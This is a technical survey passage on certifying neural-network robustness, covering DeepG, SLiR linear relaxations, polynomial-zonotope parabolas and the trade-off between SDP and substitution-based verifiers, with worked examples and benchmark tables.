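### Rotated images

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which used the same sequence of steps three years before LinSyn. DeepG aims to prove that a classifier keeps its label when someone rotates, shifts or rescales an image. Each pixel of the transformed image is a function of parameters such as the angle, and DeepG bounds that function above and below by linear functions.

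For one pixel of a handwritten digit, Balunović and colleagues sampled the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians and found brightness values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then gave the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. The line passes through the first and last samples.

DeepG's search for the worst violation also proves an upper limit on it, so DeepG does not need a separate solver like dReal. The limit for each range of angles comes from the Lipschitz argument described earlier. DeepG repeatedly splits the range with the highest limit, and stops when no limit exceeds the largest violation found so far by more than a tolerance ε. In the example, with ε = 0.02, the search returned 0.08, so the worst violation is at most 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives a valid bound, 0.97 − 0.90φ.

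The method needs few samples. In one test, 100 samples per pixel and ε = 0.01 were enough to certify 96.5% of images, and computing the bounds took 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and ε = 0.00001, the share rose only to 98.2%, while the time rose to 46 seconds.

Here too, bounding the function as a whole helped. Balunović and colleagues derived linear bounds for the separate additions and multiplications in each transformation and compared them with DeepG. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, the separate bounds certified 14% of images, while DeepG certified 90%.

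With DeepG's bounds, a verifier certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to two degrees on a network with 312,000 neurons, compared with 1.3% with interval bounds. The verifier took about nine minutes per image. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes such methods as far too slow for training, where the bounds must be recomputed constantly. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) presents a successor called Super-DeepG.

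### Lines that are valid for any slope

LinSyn is designed to minimize the area between each line and the curve, but a line that leaves a larger area can give a better bound on the network's output. α-CROWN therefore adjusts its slopes by gradient descent to improve that bound. LinSyn cannot easily do the same, because it would need a new proof for every neuron each time the slopes change.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, removed this obstacle. Their method, SLiR, treats the slope m as free and computes the smallest offset that makes the line valid:

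$$b(m)=\max_{l\le x\le u}\,\bigl(f(x)-mx\bigr).$$

The line mx + b(m) is then an upper bound for every slope m, so gradient descent can change m without invalidating the proof.

For the sigmoid and tanh, the offset of a bounding line with slope m depends only on the ends of the interval and the points where the curve has slope m, as in the test that Zhong and colleagues used. A formula gives those points. In the sigmoid example, m = 0.2043 gives x = 0.914 and an offset of 0.5271. LinSyn needed a search and a solver to establish this same line.

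GELU and Swish have no such formula, so SLiR approximates each function with short straight segments, then uses a Lipschitz bound to shift each segment until it is provably above the curve. It does this once, before gradient descent begins. The largest difference between the shifted segments and mx must occur at an endpoint of a segment, so trying a new slope takes only a few evaluations.

The search can skip many slopes. In the sigmoid example, for any upper line steeper than 0.236 or flatter than 0.028, another valid line is lower throughout the interior of the interval. Kern and colleagues restrict the search to the useful range, which they estimate from the convex hull of sampled points. When they allowed a wider range, the number of certified images for one activation function, LiSHT, fell from 86 to 79.

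The table gives the number of images, out of 100, certified on MNIST networks. The second column gives the number for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound method can certify more.

| Activation function | No counterexample found | α-CROWN | LinSyn | SLiR before adjusting slopes | SLiR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
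| Log-log | 85 | numerical failure | 23 | 23 | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | not supported | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 95 | 9 | not supported | 81 | 86 |

Before adjusting slopes, SLiR certified as many images as LinSyn, and on GELU it took about half the time (647 seconds against LinSyn's 1,345). After adjusting them, it certified three more GELU images, but the total time rose to 5,794 seconds.

SLiR gains little on tanh, which already has good hand-derived linear bounds. On a tanh network with six layers of 500 neurons, it certified 21 images and α-CROWN certified 20. Its advantage there is a simpler implementation. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

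### Parabolas with an error interval

The lines can also be replaced with parabolas. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) sample a neuron's activation function at ten evenly spaced points and fit a quadratic g(x) by least squares. They then compute an interval that provably contains the error, using closely spaced samples and the same Lipschitz argument for tanh and the sigmoid. The neuron's output is therefore g(x) plus an unknown error from that interval, so the graph lies between two vertically shifted copies of the parabola.

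For ReLU they usually use a formula instead of a fit, since it tends to be tighter. On [−2, 2] it gives g(x) = (x + 2)²/8, with an error between −0.5 and 0. The band has an area of 2, half that of the best pair of lines. In the two-neuron example, adding the two upper parabolas and substituting for x₁ and x₂ gives

$$f \le \frac{(x_1+2)^2+(x_2+2)^2}{8} = 1+u_1+\frac{u_1^2+u_2^2}{4} \le 2.5.$$

This is just enough to prove the safety limit of 2.5, without splitting the input set or solving an SDP. The example suits the method because Kochdumper and colleagues found the formula most accurate on intervals that are nearly symmetric about zero.

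Symmetric intervals are the worst case for bounding tanh with parabolas. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the best-fitting parabola on such an interval is a straight line, and no other parabola gives a narrower band. On [−5, 5], the narrowest band has an area of 9.6. The two hand-derived sectors and the output bound left an area of only 1.1, because a quadratic in both x and y can follow the curve more closely than a quadratic in x alone.

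The parabolas also become harder to handle in deeper networks. Substituting one quadratic into another gives a polynomial of degree four, and the degree doubles with each further layer. After six layers, a polynomial in the five ACAS Xu inputs could have degree 64 and about 11 million terms. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore used quadratics only in the first two layers of those networks and lines in the rest. Their method can also merge small terms into the error, which loses some precision.

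The method stores the result as a polynomial zonotope, the set of values that a list of polynomials takes when each variable ranges over [−1, 1]. Unlike the polytopes from an SDP, these sets can be curved and non-convex. This helps with feedback systems, where the verifier must follow the set of possible states through many steps and the errors accumulate. On a cruise-control benchmark with six state variables and a tanh controller, the method took 2 seconds. The published times for two earlier tools, POLAR and Verisig 2.0, were 312 and 1,512 seconds. The method failed on another tanh benchmark that POLAR solved in 3 seconds.

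CORA includes the polynomial zonotopes, but Khalife and colleagues used its ordinary zonotopes in their tanh benchmark. We therefore do not know how fitted quadratic constraints compare with fitted parabolas.

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) fitted a polynomial to the whole controller instead of to each neuron. They used regression on sampled inputs and outputs of the network, then proved a bound on the difference between the polynomial and the network. The later analysis therefore doesn't depend on the number of neurons. They applied the method to systems with 2 to 17 state variables. But a single polynomial has to approximate the whole network, and Kochdumper and colleagues report that such approximations are often imprecise.

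### Substitution or an SDP

The two-neuron example, whose true maximum is 2, shows what each shape gains and what it requires:

| Description of each neuron | Upper bound on f | How the verifier combines neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 4 | Interval arithmetic |
| Two lines | 3 | Substitution |
| Parabola and error interval | 2.5 | Substitution, with the degree doubling in each layer |
| Quadratic constraint y² = xy | 2.41 | An SDP over all neurons |

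Linear bounds scale best because they stay linear through every layer. Kern and colleagues note that the running time grows with the square of the number of layers, because the verifier repeats the substitution for each layer to find its preactivation bounds.

A quadratic constraint generally does not give y as a single function of x, so y cannot be substituted out and the SDP has to keep every neuron as a variable. This is why the SDP's solve time depends so much on width. In Khalife and colleagues' benchmark, widening a six-layer tanh network with ten inputs from 16 to 64 neurons per layer raised the SDP time from 3.7 to 301 seconds, while α-CROWN took about 23 seconds at both widths.

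In return, an SDP can use facts about several neurons at once, such as the slope restriction between two neurons or the products of ReLU outputs. Linear bounds can do some of this too, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026), which uses linear inequalities that each involve several neurons. Computing these for a whole network takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz use them only for a few neurons where ordinary lines are likely to be too loose. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness problems and took 17% less time.

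The fitted tanh constraints do not yet make full use of the SDP because each describes only one neuron. The hand-derived slope coupling is valid for tanh and could be added to the same SDP, but Khalife and colleagues did not include it in their tanh benchmark.
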